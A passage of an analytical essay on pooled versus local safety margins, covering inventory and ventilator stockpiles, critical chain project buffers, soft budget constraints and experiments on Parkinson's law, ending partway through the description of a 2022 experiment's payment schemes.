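The formula works well for very heavy tails and overstates the gain for milder ones. In the simulations, pooling 50 sites saves very different amounts under lognormal and exponential demand, even though the two have the same variance. So a planner who knows only the standard deviation can't tell how much pooling will save. The gain can also be small when the variance is finite. When Bimpikis and Markakis cut off a power law with α = 1.2 at 150 units, one and a half times the mean used in their tables, pooling 50 sites still gave a ratio of only 2.91.

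As evidence of such tails, Bimpikis and Markakis cite an estimate of α = 1.2 for books sold by Amazon and report their own estimates of 1.04 for films on Netflix and 1.38 for 626 types of sneaker at a North American retailer. These figures describe how demand varies between products, not how demand for one product varies from week to week, so they are most relevant to a new title or shoe, for which a seller has only the record of similar products to go by. A novel that becomes a bestseller in one city will probably sell well in others too, and then demand at the sites isn't independent and pooling saves even less than the formula suggests. For a staple with years of steady sales, the normal model is a more reasonable starting point.

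Gerchak and He (2001) point out in *On the Relation Between the Benefits of Risk Pooling and the Variability of Demand* that pooling never raises total cost, whether or not demands are independent, because the central store can always hold the sum of the separate stocks and do at least as well. However, the best central stock may be larger than that sum.

Pooling can increase the stock held when needs are rare. Suppose two factories each need ten spare parts in one week out of five and none in the other four, and that a leftover part costs $1 and a missing one costs $3. A factory on its own holds no parts, because each would go unused 80% of the time, costing an expected 80 cents to save an expected 60 cents. If the factories share a store and their needs are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one needs parts, so each of the first ten saves an expected $1.08 and costs an expected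 64 cents. The store therefore holds ten parts, and the total expected cost falls from $12 to $7.60 a week. Anyone who wants pooling to reduce the stock as well as the cost has to check that the separate units already hold a margin.

### The shortages of 2020

The United States keeps a pooled reserve of emergency medical supplies, the Strategic National Stockpile. In early 2020, officials estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, in a severe outbreak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Much-needed supplies for responding to COVID-19 remain limited* reports that the stockpile held 12 million unexpired respirators that February, about a third of 1% of the estimated need. Wyoming Public Media (2020) gives 24 million for January, still less than 1%.

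Hospitals across the country wanted masks at the same time, so no state had a comfortable surplus to offset another's shortage. By 8 April the health department was sending out all the protective equipment it had left (Biesecker 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*). The stock of ventilators also fell, from 16,600 in early March to 9,800 available on 3 April, according to the Federation.

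New orders couldn't fill the gap quickly, because suppliers faced the same surge. New York State had ordered 17,000 ventilators at $25,000 each but expected only 2,500 within two weeks, according to *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020). Eppen's single-period model assumes that nobody can reorder, which is too pessimistic for a hospital in an ordinary year but was close to the truth in April 2020.

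Twelve million masks would have been far too few in any warehouse, so the shortage doesn't prove that local stocks would have done better. The government's first mistake was to hold so little. *Building a More Resilient Strategic National Stockpile*, a statement by the US health department (HHS), reports that by 20 October the stockpile held eight times as many N95s and ventilators as before the pandemic, as part of an $8.8 billion programme. A month later it had 142 million masks, less than half of the government's goal of 300 million. The shortage does illustrate the right-hand side of the correlation table: when everyone needs the reserve at once, it has to be nearly as large as all the local reserves it replaces.

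Huang, Araz and colleagues had measured this problem in Texas before the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics* (2017), they compared the peak-week need for ventilators in the state's eight health regions over six flu seasons and the 2009 pandemic. The correlation between pairs of regions averaged 0.72. With eight equal regions and ρ = 0.7, a central reserve would need 86% as much safety stock as the regions would hold separately, a saving of only 14%.

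Huang and colleagues weighed this small gain against an assumed loss, that one in five ventilators sent from a central store would not be put to effective use. Their model's recommended stockpile for a mild pandemic was 272 ventilators, enough to keep the expected number of patients left without one at five or fewer. Only 12 of these were in the central store. The central share grew when they assumed less waste or weaker correlation.

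### When the peaks come at different times

Huang and colleagues also assumed that the state could send each central ventilator to only one region and not move it again. This leaves out an important benefit of pooling, since many patients can use the same ventilator in turn. Even if two regions have equally severe epidemics, so that the heights of their peaks are perfectly correlated, they may peak in different weeks and be able to share a ventilator.

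Suppose one state needs 1,000 extra ventilators in April and 100 in July, and another needs 100 in April and 1,000 in July. If each keeps its own stock, they must hold 2,000 in total, but a shared stock of 1,100 is enough for both. If the epidemic turns out twice as bad in both states, the figures become 4,000 and 2,200, so sharing still reduces the number needed by 45%. Sharing lets the same stock meet almost twice as much demand, but it doesn't protect the states from having underestimated the epidemic.

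Something like this occurred in 2020, when daily cases peaked in New York in April and in Florida and California around July and August. *Pandemic risk management* (2020) shows these peaks in a thought experiment about an alliance of the three states. New York could have borrowed in the spring and lent in the summer. In *From predictions to prescriptions*, Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020) combined a forecast of the epidemic with a model for moving ventilators between states and from the federal stockpile. They found that a limited number of transfers between states could have eliminated the shortages of April 2020.

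That calculation shows what was physically possible, but governors might not have agreed to it. In early April, officials in Florida couldn't be sure that their own peak was months away, and a state that lends its ventilators too close to its peak may not get them back in time. The gap between peaks has to be longer than the time a patient needs the ventilator plus the time to move it. Doctors in Italy estimated that critical cases needed one for 15 to 20 days. The gap between New York's peak and Florida's was long enough for one ventilator to treat several patients in turn, but there may be hardly any gap between neighbouring regions of Texas in an ordinary flu season.

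Masks are harder to share in this way because hospitals use them up. A state that gives away a million masks in April can replace them by July only if factories have made another million by then. *A Global Sharing Mechanism of Resources* models communities that produce protective equipment and share their stocks. In the model, sharing never left a cooperating community worse off as long as the communities' epidemics began far enough apart. Measures that slowed the spread helped by lengthening the time between peaks.

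## The case for margins held by each unit

People who defend local margins usually start from cases where pooled reserves can't help in time. A customer needs a part within the hour but the stock is in a central store, or a crane driver arrives on Tuesday to find the site not ready and the project's spare days are all at the end. Few of these defenders dispute the arithmetic of pooling. Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester (2001), in *Critical Chain Project Scheduling*, criticise the critical chain method at length but agree that a planner should move safety time out of the separate tasks. They object to what the method assumes about people and to how rigidly it treats the plan.

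### When the estimates contain no padding

A manager who cuts every estimate assumes that every team has padded. Grant and Gergely (2012) report in *Critical chain project management* that Raz, Barnes and Dvir disputed this, among other objections, in *A critical look at critical chain project management*. They argued that advocates of critical chain have no scientific evidence that all teams overestimate, or that teams then use up the extra time.

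If only some teams pad their estimates, a uniform cut hurts the honest teams most. Suppose four of the five teams in the earlier example ask for their padded 13.84 days, while the fifth asks for the 10 days it expects to need. Halving every request leaves each team that padded with a 15% chance of finishing within its allowance, and the honest team with a 5% chance.

Herroelen and Leus also doubt that a task has one fixed distribution of durations. A manager can add overtime or an extra shift to a late task, and the last half of the work might then take only a fifth of the time. An advance estimate with even odds of being met may therefore mean little.

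Advocates can reply that the planner should ask each team for two estimates instead of cutting one by formula, and that a shared reserve covers the remaining errors. Trietsch (2005) strengthens this reply in *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet?*, arguing that if the estimates within a project tend to be wrong in the same direction, the project buffer must be much larger than it would be if delays were independent. He recommends a fixed amount plus a fraction of the project's length, both based on past projects and the relative costs of finishing early and late. This justifies keeping a pooled reserve, but it doesn't support Goldratt's promise that pooling will make schedules much shorter.

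### Padding again after a cut

Teams that expect their estimates to be cut can inflate them. Suppose the manager announces that she will halve every estimate and put half of the time removed into the project buffer. A team that wants to keep its 13.84 days now asks for 27.7. After the cut, the five tasks still have 69.2 days in total and the buffer adds 34.6, so the plan allows 103.8 days for work that should take 50.

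The teams have kept all 19.2 days of their old padding. It is now a hidden margin, which is padding that a unit keeps without declaring it after its margin has officially moved to the pool. The project therefore has two reserves, but the manager knows only about the pool.

Critical chain advocates answer that teams have no reason to pad their estimates once the manager abolishes task due dates and stops blaming people for overruns. The manager can also check for padding by counting overruns. About ten tasks in twenty should overrun if each estimate honestly gives even odds of finishing on time, but only about two if each gives a 90% chance. The chance of four or fewer overruns in twenty honest estimates is 0.6%, so anyone who keeps padding should stand out.

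But the check is easy to defeat. If nobody minds an overrun, a team whose record looks too good can hold finished work until a day after its estimate. Raz and his co-authors also question why a team's daily report of the days remaining should contain less padding than its original estimate. A manager who understands the work, or has records from before the change, can probably keep hidden margins small. She may have neither advantage with an outside contractor whose price depends on the estimate, and the objection still applies there.

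### Contractors and specialists who need a date

The critical chain method requires people to start as soon as the previous task ends. An employee in the same building may be able to, but a contractor with other clients often can't. Herroelen and colleagues point out that projects have to book key staff and equipment in advance and work around suppliers' fixed delivery dates. *Generating Robust Project Baseline Schedules* (Herroelen, 2007) adds that a schedule is also the basis for agreements with suppliers and subcontractors.

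Critical chain scheduling usually relies on a resource buffer, which warns the next person on the chain that work is about to reach her. Herroelen and Leus ask what she should do when the warning arrives. If she drops another job, the warning has caused the multitasking that the method forbids. If she keeps herself free in advance, her idle time is itself a local margin.

Suppose the fifth task needs a hired crane, which can't come before its booked day but will wait if the site is late. The first four tasks take 40 days on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days, so a crane booked for day 40 has an even chance of arriving before the site is ready. To be 90% confident that the site will be ready, the manager must book the crane for day 47.7.

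| | One buffer at the end, no booking | Crane booked for day 47.7 | Local margin for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before the fifth task | None | 7.7 days | 15.4 days |
| Date with a 90% chance of success | Day 58.6 | Day 62.0 | – |
| Planned finish | Day 58.6 | Day 62.0 | Day 69.2 |

The booking adds only 3.4 days to the promised date but moves the average finish from day 50 to day 58, because the project can no longer use time saved on the first four tasks.

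Advocates of pooling can reasonably reply that standard critical chain practice, as Herroelen and colleagues mention, allows a separate project buffer for each deliverable, so a planner can treat "site ready for the crane" as a deliverable and give it a buffer. They then concede that one reserve at the end isn't enough. But the crane's buffer is still a pool, since it covers four tasks with 7.7 days, while separate margins would take 15.4 days. The contractor needs a reliable date, and that doesn't require a margin on every task before it.

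### Keeping the rest of the plan stable

Without a booking, all the start dates in the middle of the project drift. If the five tasks follow one another immediately, the second starts on average 2.4 days away from its planned date and the fifth 4.8 days away. The end buffer doesn't reduce this drift. Advocates of pooled buffers reply that those dates were never promises, which is a sufficient answer when everyone is free to move, but not when a change of date costs somebody money.

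Feeding buffers, which protect the critical chain from late side branches, may not help either. Herroelen and colleagues construct a project in which one task runs slightly late and holds up a second task that needs the same resource, which then delays a task on the critical chain. Neither of the project's two feeding buffers has lost even a third of its length, so the manager gets no warning.

Critics also object to keeping the same critical chain throughout a project. Leach defended the practice with an experiment by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a target. Adjusting the funnel after each miss scatters the marbles more widely than leaving it alone. Leach argued that a manager who replans after every small delay makes the same mistake.

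Herroelen and colleagues answer that a project performs each task only once, and that a delay changes the best plan for the remaining work. In one of their examples, two tasks compete for a resource, and swapping them after an earlier task runs late finishes the project sooner. Herroelen and Leus's simulations also favoured regular replanning. The original chain is also not always the obvious one to keep, since three commercial programs scheduled the same seven-task project in 7, 8 and 9 periods, with different critical chains. Adding buffers of half those lengths, rounded up, would give the client an estimate of 11, 12 or 14 periods.

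The critics have the stronger argument here, but it supports replanning rather than local margins. Trietsch wants managers to update the plan whenever the critical path changes, but he also wants estimates without padding. If a side branch has too little buffer, he would start both it and the main path at once and enlarge the project buffer. He points out that delaying the main path to make room for a feeding buffer guarantees a delay in order to avoid a possible delay of the same length or less.

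### Stock close to the customer

A simpler argument for local stock is that goods take time to arrive. Suppose ten factories each keep a spare pump at a cost of $2,000 a year, and a central store could serve all ten with three pumps. Pooling would save $14,000 a year, or $1,400 per factory. But a pump from the central store arrives 23 hours later than one already on site, and each hour of lost production costs $500, so every breakdown costs an extra $11,500. A factory that expects more than one breakdown in about eight years should keep its own pump. If the machine can run slowly while it waits, at a cost of $50 an hour, the threshold rises to 1.2 breakdowns a year.

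Pooling also raises transport costs. A firm pays for the longer delivery on every unit it sells, but pooling saves money only on the stock held against uncertainty. In the earlier example of nine warehouses, pooling saved 27 cents per unit sold. If weekly demand at each warehouse had a standard deviation of 5 units instead of 20, the saving would be only 7 cents, and the longer lorry journey could easily cost more than that. Pooling therefore suits small, expensive goods with erratic sales better than bulky goods with steady sales, which belong near the customer.

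Separate margins also let managers use local knowledge. A depot manager may hear about a festival or a new customer weeks before head office does. If she can order for the demand she foresees, her safety stock has to cover only the rest. But local knowledge must be very good to make up for the loss of pooling. If demand is independent across sites, the nine managers would have to foresee eight ninths of the variance to bring their combined safety stock down to the 99 units a single store needs. With a correlation of 0.25 between sites, a single store would need more stock, and foreseeing two thirds of the variance would be enough to match it.

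A central planner could get the same benefit if the managers told her what they knew, but some of that knowledge is hard to put into a forecast, and managers who fear running short have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Local knowledge is a reason to hold stock locally mainly when the centre can't get it in time or can't trust it.

### When a whole site fails

Besides the uncertainty about how much customers will want, there is a risk that a fire, flood or strike will make the stock itself unavailable. Holding stock in several places is safer against that risk.

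Suppose a firm can keep 400 units in one depot or 100 in each of four, and every depot has an independent 5% chance of losing all its stock. The expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20 units either way. The standard deviation of the loss is 400 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or 87 units, for the single depot and 21.8 units for each small depot. The four small depots' variances add, so the standard deviation of their total loss is √4 × 21.8, or 44 units.

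| | Four depots of 100 units | One depot of 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 20 units | 20 units |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 44 units | 87 units |
| Chance of losing something | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 1.4% | 5% |
| Chance of losing everything | 0.0006% | 5% |

Splitting the stock among four depots makes small losses more common and disasters much rarer. Whether this is better depends on how the harm grows with the size of the loss. A firm that loses the same amount of money on every missing unit should be indifferent. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, as it might when a hospital runs out of one supply after another, the expected harm is about 3.5 times as high with one depot as with four. But a firm that needs all 400 units to fill a single order should prefer one depot, because the full stock is available 95% of the time with one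 depot and 81% of the time with four.

The calculation also assumes that the depots fail independently. Four depots on the same flood plain, or four that depend on the same computer system, offer much less protection.

A firm can pool its stock against swings in demand and also split it against site failures, because pooling depends on who may use the stock and splitting depends on where it is kept. For example, it can keep its 400 units in four depots and let each depot supply the others' customers. It then pays for more transport and has to know what each depot holds. Spare days in a schedule have no physical location, so the risk of a site failing gives a project manager little reason to spread them out.

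### Small local margins with a shared reserve behind them

Most of these objections call for some local margin, but less than each unit would hold by itself. Suppose each of the nine warehouses keeps 10 units of safety stock, and a central store sends more in the same week to any warehouse that runs out. If demand varies as before, independently across the warehouses, the central store needs about 82 units for a 95% chance of covering their combined shortfall.

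| | Separate stocks | Local stock and shared reserve | One central stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety stock | 296 units | 172 units | 99 units |
| Chance that no customer goes short | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Weeks in which a warehouse needs no help | 95% | 69% | – |
| Safety stock left if the central store fails | 296 units | 90 units | None |

The mixed system holds 73 more units than a single store, but most customers get their goods locally, and the warehouses still have stock if the centre fails. It also holds 124 fewer units than separate stocks and gives better service.

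A project can do the equivalent by putting small buffers before the few tasks whose dates matter and keeping the rest of the margin at the end. In Herroelen's method for placing these buffers, the planner estimates the probability that each task will start late and multiplies it by the cost of moving that task's start by one period. She adds one period of buffer before the task with the highest score, recalculates, and repeats until another period would not help or would make the project miss its deadline. In his example with eight tasks, the first period goes to a task with an estimated 74% chance of a late start and a cost of 7 per period, which gives a score of 5.18.

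The costs in that example range from 2 to 7 for the separate tasks, but missing the final date costs 38 per period. Large penalties for late completion are realistic, and Herroelen cites the renovation of the European Commission's Berlaymont building in Brussels, where the penalty was €221,000 for each month of delay. When the final date matters this much and the people doing the intermediate tasks can adapt, nearly all the margin belongs at the end. A project that depends on several contractors with fixed bookings needs more margin along the way.

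Sites should hold a larger share of stock themselves when waiting is expensive, transport is slow or the central store might fail. They should also hold more when they all tend to need extra stock at the same time, because pooling then saves less and even a modest delivery cost can outweigh the saving. A central reserve is most valuable when goods are expensive to hold and easy to move.

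## The case against a central purse: the soft budget constraint

The calculations so far assume that a central reserve doesn't change the need it covers. This is reasonable for warehouses and ventilators, since a central store doesn't increase a warehouse's sales and a state ventilator reserve doesn't increase a region's flu cases. But people may spend more once they know that someone will cover an overrun, and a reserve sized from past overruns will then be too small.

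### Firms that expected a rescue

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could make losses year after year without closing. The state kept them going with subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) calls a firm's budget constraint softer the more likely the firm thinks it is that someone else will pay for its excess spending. A firm that has never needed a rescue can therefore still have a soft budget constraint, if it expects to be rescued when it overspends.

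Suppose a tonne of steel costs $100 and would add $70 to a factory's output. A manager who pays her own bills doesn't buy it. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the state will cover the expense, the steel costs her an expected $60 and she orders it. She would still order it if the price rose to $110, because her expected cost would be $66.

When many factories order more than they can use profitably, suppliers run short. A manager who can't count on the next delivery then stores whatever she can get, which makes the shortage worse. Soft central funding can therefore leave an economy with large local margins as well as a large central purse.

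Not every kind of rescue raises a factory's demand for inputs. If the state gives each loss-making factory the same fixed sum, another tonne of steel still costs the factory the full $100. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) sets out conditions under which soft budgets do raise that demand, for subsidy rates that are fixed, random or dependent on what the firm does.

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extended the idea well beyond socialism. Its definition involves an organisation with a budget to keep to, such as a hospital or a city, and a supporter willing to cover some or all of its deficit, such as a ministry, a bank or a parent company. The problem begins when the organisation expects to be rescued and behaves differently as a result, so one unexpected rescue isn't enough. The supporter would like to rule out a rescue in advance,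 but when the deficit appears it prefers to pay.

### Why the centre pays for a bad project

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* that the supporter may prefer to pay for purely financial reasons. In their model, a unit asks a funder to pay for a project. A good project costs 1 and is finished after a year. A bad one has produced nothing by then and needs another 1, after which it returns, say, 1.5. The unit knows from the start which kind it has, but the funder finds out only after committing the first payment.

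A bad project costs 2, paid in two instalments of 1, and returns 1.5. The funder would reject it if it could recognise it, because it loses 0.5. After a year, however, the first instalment cannot be recovered. The funder then continues the project, because paying another 1 to get back 1.5 reduces its total loss from 1 to 0.5.

Suppose the unit's manager personally gains 0.2 in reputation and experience if a project is finished, and loses 0.1 in wasted effort if it is cancelled.

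| Bad project | Not proposed | Stopped after the first payment | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central funder | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manager | 0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The manager can predict that the funder will choose to lose 0.5 rather than 1, so she proposes the project. She wouldn't propose it if she expected the funder to stop it. The funder would therefore benefit from a promise never to make second payments, but nobody will believe it, because after a year both sides gain by breaking it.

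A funder that cares about the manager is even easier to exploit. Suppose the second payment would bring in only 0.9. A funder that considers only its own money stops the project, but one that also counts the manager's 0.2 sees a total benefit of 1.1 and pays.

### Why scattered funders can refuse

Now suppose that two funders have 1 each. The first pays for the first year and has nothing left, so a bad project needs the second funder's money to continue. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second funder can't count on getting 1.5 for its 1, because the return depends on how closely the first funder supervises the project, which the second can't observe.

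For example, suppose the finished project pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the supervision needed for a probability of success *a* costs (8/3) × *a*². A sole funder keeps the whole return, so it chooses *a* = 0.75, which maximises 4*a* − (8/3)*a*². It expects to receive 3 and spends 1.5 on supervision, which leaves the 1.5 in the example above.

The second funder needs to recover its investment of 1 on average. If it expects a 75% chance of success, it asks for 1/0.75 = 1.33 of the 4 that a success returns. The first funder now keeps only 2.67 if the project succeeds, so it supervises less, and the chance of success falls to 50%. The second funder can foresee this and asks for more, which weakens supervision further.

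| Chance of success the second funder expects | Repayment it asks for | Left for the first funder | Chance of success after the first funder adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.33 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 25% | 4.00 | 0 | 0% |

With these numbers, the second funder would lose money on average whatever repayment it was promised, so it refuses. The manager foresees the refusal and doesn't propose the bad project. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason why scattered funders are stricter, which is that a rescue is harder to arrange when more parties have to agree to it.

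They point out that a funder's size matters less than its liquidity, the money it still has to lend. A large bank that has lent out everything may be unable to rescue a project, while a state that can print money always can. This is awkward for advocates of pooling, because a pooled reserve keeps unspent money in one place, where it is available for rescues.

### The good projects that strict funders lose

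Suppose 100 units seek funding. Ninety have good projects that cost 1 and return 1.3, and ten have bad projects. Scattered funders attract only the good projects, which create a surplus of 90 × 0.3 = 27. A central funder also attracts the bad ones, which lose 5 in total and reduce the surplus to 22.

The 90 capable units might also have the option of a slow project that costs 1 in each of two years and then returns 3. After the first year it looks the same as a bad project. If all 90 choose it, a central funder that pays for the second year gains 90 on them. Even if the funder loses all 20 it spends on the ten bad projects, its surplus is 70.

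Scattered funders may never see these slow projects. If they believe any unfinished project is probably bad, they refuse the second payment. Capable managers anticipate this and choose quick projects, so only bad projects would ever need a second payment, which makes the funders' belief correct. The surplus stays at 27. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that this can happen no matter how few of the units are bad. They suggest it may help explain why British and American firms seemed more short-termist than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on long relationships with banks, though they call the model highly stylised.

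Refusing any second payment is therefore a good policy for routine work, where a long delay usually means something is wrong, but not for research, where even the best projects may have nothing to show after a year.

### Insurance, carelessness and the race to draw first

A shared reserve affects the units that draw on it in three ways, and its designers want only the first. Suppose five teams each expect to spend $10,000 and share a reserve of $8,600, the amount that gave 90% confidence in the earlier example.

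The first effect is insurance. A team that has bad luck draws on the reserve, and the teams' expected spending stays at $50,000. All the savings calculated in earlier sections come from this effect.

The second is that the reserve rewards carelessness, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose each team can spend $300 on checks that reduce its expected overrun by $1,000. A team that pays for its own overruns will run the checks. If the reserve covers 80% of any overrun, the checks save the team only $200, so it skips them. If all five teams skip the checks, they save $1,500 but add $5,000 to their expected overruns. The reserve pays $4,000 of that, nearly half of what it holds.

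The third effect is the common-pool problem, in which each user gets the whole benefit of what it takes from a shared fund but bears only part of the cost. Suppose the centre never adds to the $8,600 and divides whatever is left equally among the teams at the end of the year. A team that draws $1,000 gives up only $200 of its own refund, so it gains by spending the money on anything worth more than $200 to it. With fifty teams, that threshold falls to $20. A team that expects the others to behave this way also has reason to draw early, before the money runs out, and may keep what it draws as a hidden margin.

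A centre that refuses to top up the reserve prevents a soft budget constraint but not this race, which may even speed up if units know that no more money is coming. A soft budget constraint can also arise without the race, since it requires only one unit, as in the refinancing game.

Swedish municipalities provide some evidence of the common-pool problem. Between 1947 and 1951, before a reform merged many rural municipalities, those due to merge took on extra debt equal to about 2.8% of average income, knowing that their future partners would help repay it. Municipalities joining larger groups would bear a smaller share of their own debt, but they didn't borrow more than the other merging municipalities, so the prospect of sharing repayment explains only part of the extra borrowing.

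### How much more do units spend when they expect help?

Researchers can't measure the effect of expecting help just by comparing the debts of units that got help with those of units that didn't. A municipality deep in debt is more likely to get a grant, so the debt may have caused the rescue.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, tested the theory on Sweden's local governments. The central government gave them 1,408 discretionary grants between 1979 and 1992. It decided on these case by case, so a municipality in difficulty could hope for one but had no right to it. Pettersson-Lidbom estimates that a local government increases its debt by more than 20% on average when its budget constraint goes from hard to soft.

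*An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003), an earlier working paper, found a smaller effect. It covered 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts, and used instrumental variables to isolate differences in bailout expectations that don't stem from a municipality's own finances. It estimated that soft budgets raise debt by 6 to 10%. The later estimate is at least twice as large, even though the two papers study the same country and share an author, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

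Neither figure measures waste, because a municipality may borrow to build a school it would have built later anyway. A 20% rise in debt is also much smaller than a 20% rise in spending. If a municipality's debt equals half its annual budget, the extra borrowing amounts to a tenth of one year's spending, perhaps spread over several years.

Evidence from the United States suggests that many local governments pay for much of their own overspending. A city that runs a deficit must eventually cut spending, raise more revenue or receive larger grants. Buettner and Wildasin (2005), in *The Dynamics of Municipal Fiscal Adjustment*, tracked which of these happened in more than 1,000 municipalities over a quarter of a century. A large part of the adjustment came from later changes in the municipalities' own spending, as one would expect if their budgets were fairly hard. But this is weaker evidence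 than a test of expectations, because cities may cut spending and still hope for grants to cover the rest.

Even a small effect on spending can cancel the benefit of pooling. In the example of the five teams, pooling frees $10,600 of the total budget. If the teams would have returned any unspent margin at the end of the year, pooling saves only the cost of tying up that money, which at 10% a year is $1,060, or about 2% of the expected spending of $50,000. If the prospect of a rescue then makes the teams spend 3% more, pooling loses money. Pooling can still save money if the teams would have spent their local margins anyway (the Parkinson effect).

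### Rules, partial cover and prices

Supporters of pooling reply that a reserve doesn't have to pay every claim. The centre can set rules for what it covers, pay only part of each overrun, or charge units for what they draw. Each remedy requires the centre to refuse a different request: to cover a claim outside the rules, to pay the rest of an overrun, or to waive a charge.

The centre might adopt a rule that the reserve covers equipment failures but never a second year of funding. In the refinancing game, it would have to follow this rule even when breaking it would save 0.5. It may be willing to do so if other units are watching. By refusing, the centre gives up 0.5 today but saves 0.5 later for each bad project it deters, so it comes out ahead if it deters more than one.

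Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that bureaucrats who supervise failing state-owned firms prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because giving up would mean admitting their own failure. A rule against bailouts is therefore more credible if the person who applies it didn't approve the original project. Programmes differ in who decides on bailouts, and an AI system in charge of a reserve might also be too lenient.

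With partial cover, a unit pays a fixed share of its own overruns. In the example of the checks, any cover below 70% makes them worthwhile, since the team then saves more than $300. In the refinancing game, a manager who must fund a quarter of the second payment from her own budget loses 0.25 to gain 0.2, so she doesn't propose the bad project. The centre no longer has to refuse the whole payment, but it must insist on the unit's share. If the unit has no money, the centre still gains by paying that share too. Partial cover also provides less insurance, so each unit needs a small local margin for its share.

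Prices work best against the common-pool problem. If a team that draws $1,000 this year gets $1,000 less next year, it no longer gains from a purchase worth only $200. The reserve then works as a lender, helping a team through a bad year but leaving it to bear the cost of its bad luck over time. A centre that wants to offer insurance can instead charge a premium in advance and raise it for teams that draw often. Either way, the centre must be willing to collect from a team that is already short of money, because a team that expects its debt to be written off will treat the loan as a gift.

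There is also some evidence from Sweden that such arrangements can help. *Institutions improving fiscal performance* compared budget rules across Swedish municipalities and found larger surpluses where units had to carry their deficits forward and where managers risked dismissal for them. Surpluses were also larger where municipalities had centralised their budgeting, which suggests that a strong centre can be compatible with hard budgets. The comparison doesn't prove that the rules caused the surpluses, since better-run municipalities may simply be more likely to adopt such rules.

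Returning the margins to the units imposes discipline only if each unit may keep what it saves and the centre can refuse to replace what it loses. A unit with its own margin of 1 could finish the bad project without asking anyone, but it won't start one if it keeps whatever it doesn't spend, because the manager's benefit of 0.2 is smaller than the loss of 0.5. If the centre takes back unspent money at the end of the year, though, the unit loses nothing by spending it. And if the centre has other funds, a unit that has used up its margin can still ask for a rescue.

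## Do people use up the time and money they are given?

Goldratt's case for pooling assumes that most teams use up their padding even when they don't need it. Managers who agree with him usually cite Parkinson's law, but the evidence for that law came later and supports a narrower claim.

### An essay about officials

Parkinson (1955), in *Parkinson's Law*, opened with the remark that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion." He called this a commonplace and illustrated it with an old lady who takes a whole day to send a postcard, a task that would take a busy man three minutes. She spends an hour finding the card, another looking for her spectacles and twenty minutes deciding whether to take an umbrella to the pillar box. The essay contains no measurements of how long people take to do tasks.

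Parkinson then announced a law about the number of civil servants. He argued that an overworked official would rather have two subordinates than one colleague who might become a rival, and that the new staff then make work for each other, until seven people produce the reply that one used to write. He offered staff figures as proof. The British Admiralty had 2,000 officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928, although the number of capital ships in commission had fallen from 62 to 20. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, when colonies were becoming independent.

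Parkinson used these two departments to derive a formula in which staff numbers always grow by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year, whatever the amount of work. According to Time, he regarded the law as satire. The staff figures may be useful for studying bureaucracy, but they don't show that an engineer with three spare days slows down.

### Students with too much time

Several American psychologists tested the opening remark anyway. Elliot Aronson of the University of Texas became interested after spending three weeks on a lecture he could have written in three hours. Time reported that he gave one group of students five minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and another group fifteen. He then gave both groups a similar task with no time limit. The five-minute group again took about five minutes, but the fifteen-minute group took eight on average.

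The task without a limit is the more informative one because both groups could stop whenever they liked. Students used to a generous allowance took about 60% longer than the others, so a margin can affect people's habits even after it has gone. However, they took only three extra minutes, though they had been allowed ten extra the first time.

These students may have spent the extra time trying to prepare a better talk rather than wasting it. Someone given fifteen minutes may conclude that the experimenter expects a better talk than anyone could prepare in five. The time limit then works as a goal, and a manager who shortens it also lowers the standard people aim for. To tell this apart from idling, an experimenter has to compare the quality of the work or hold it constant.

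Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, thought nobody had yet shown the effect in individuals without some flaw in the method. Their students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Before the third set, the experimenters told some of them that the fourth had been cancelled. These students spent longer on the third set than those who still expected a fourth, although the set was the same.

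The result held in two exact repetitions and in a fourth study with a different task, in which participants checked unpleasant phrases against an objective criterion. The change of task is useful because an objective criterion leaves less room for extra care than a task with faces, where a conscientious student can always look once more. Four studies with the same result are unlikely to be a fluke, but they don't show how people behave over weeks of paid work.

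These results should also worry advocates of pooling a little. The students slowed down because they had spare time after the task, not because they were given longer to do it. A project buffer is also spare time at the end, so teams that can see a large one may slow down in the same way.

### Slowing down to match an estimate

When a task finishes on time, its estimate may have been accurate, or the worker may have had time to spare and slowed down. In *Hidden inefficiency*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022) designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases, with 198 participants in Sydney, most of them business students. Each participant was given five tables of 100 cells, with an S or a 5 in each cell, and had to tick every S. The software didn't show the next table until the current one was correct, so everyone delivered work of the same quality.

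Participants first solved a practice table. They then estimated how long the five tables would take, solved them, and repeated the exercise twice more. There were four ways of paying them:

- For accuracy, a participant earned 20 Australian dollars minus ten cents for every second between the estimate and the actual time, down to a minimum of zero.
- For speed, she earned $3,000 divided by the number of seconds she took, which comes to $10 for five minutes, plus a fixed $10.
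- For accuracy and speed together, she earned the accuracy payment plus the $3,000 divided by her time.
- For a flat fee, she earned $20 whatever she did.

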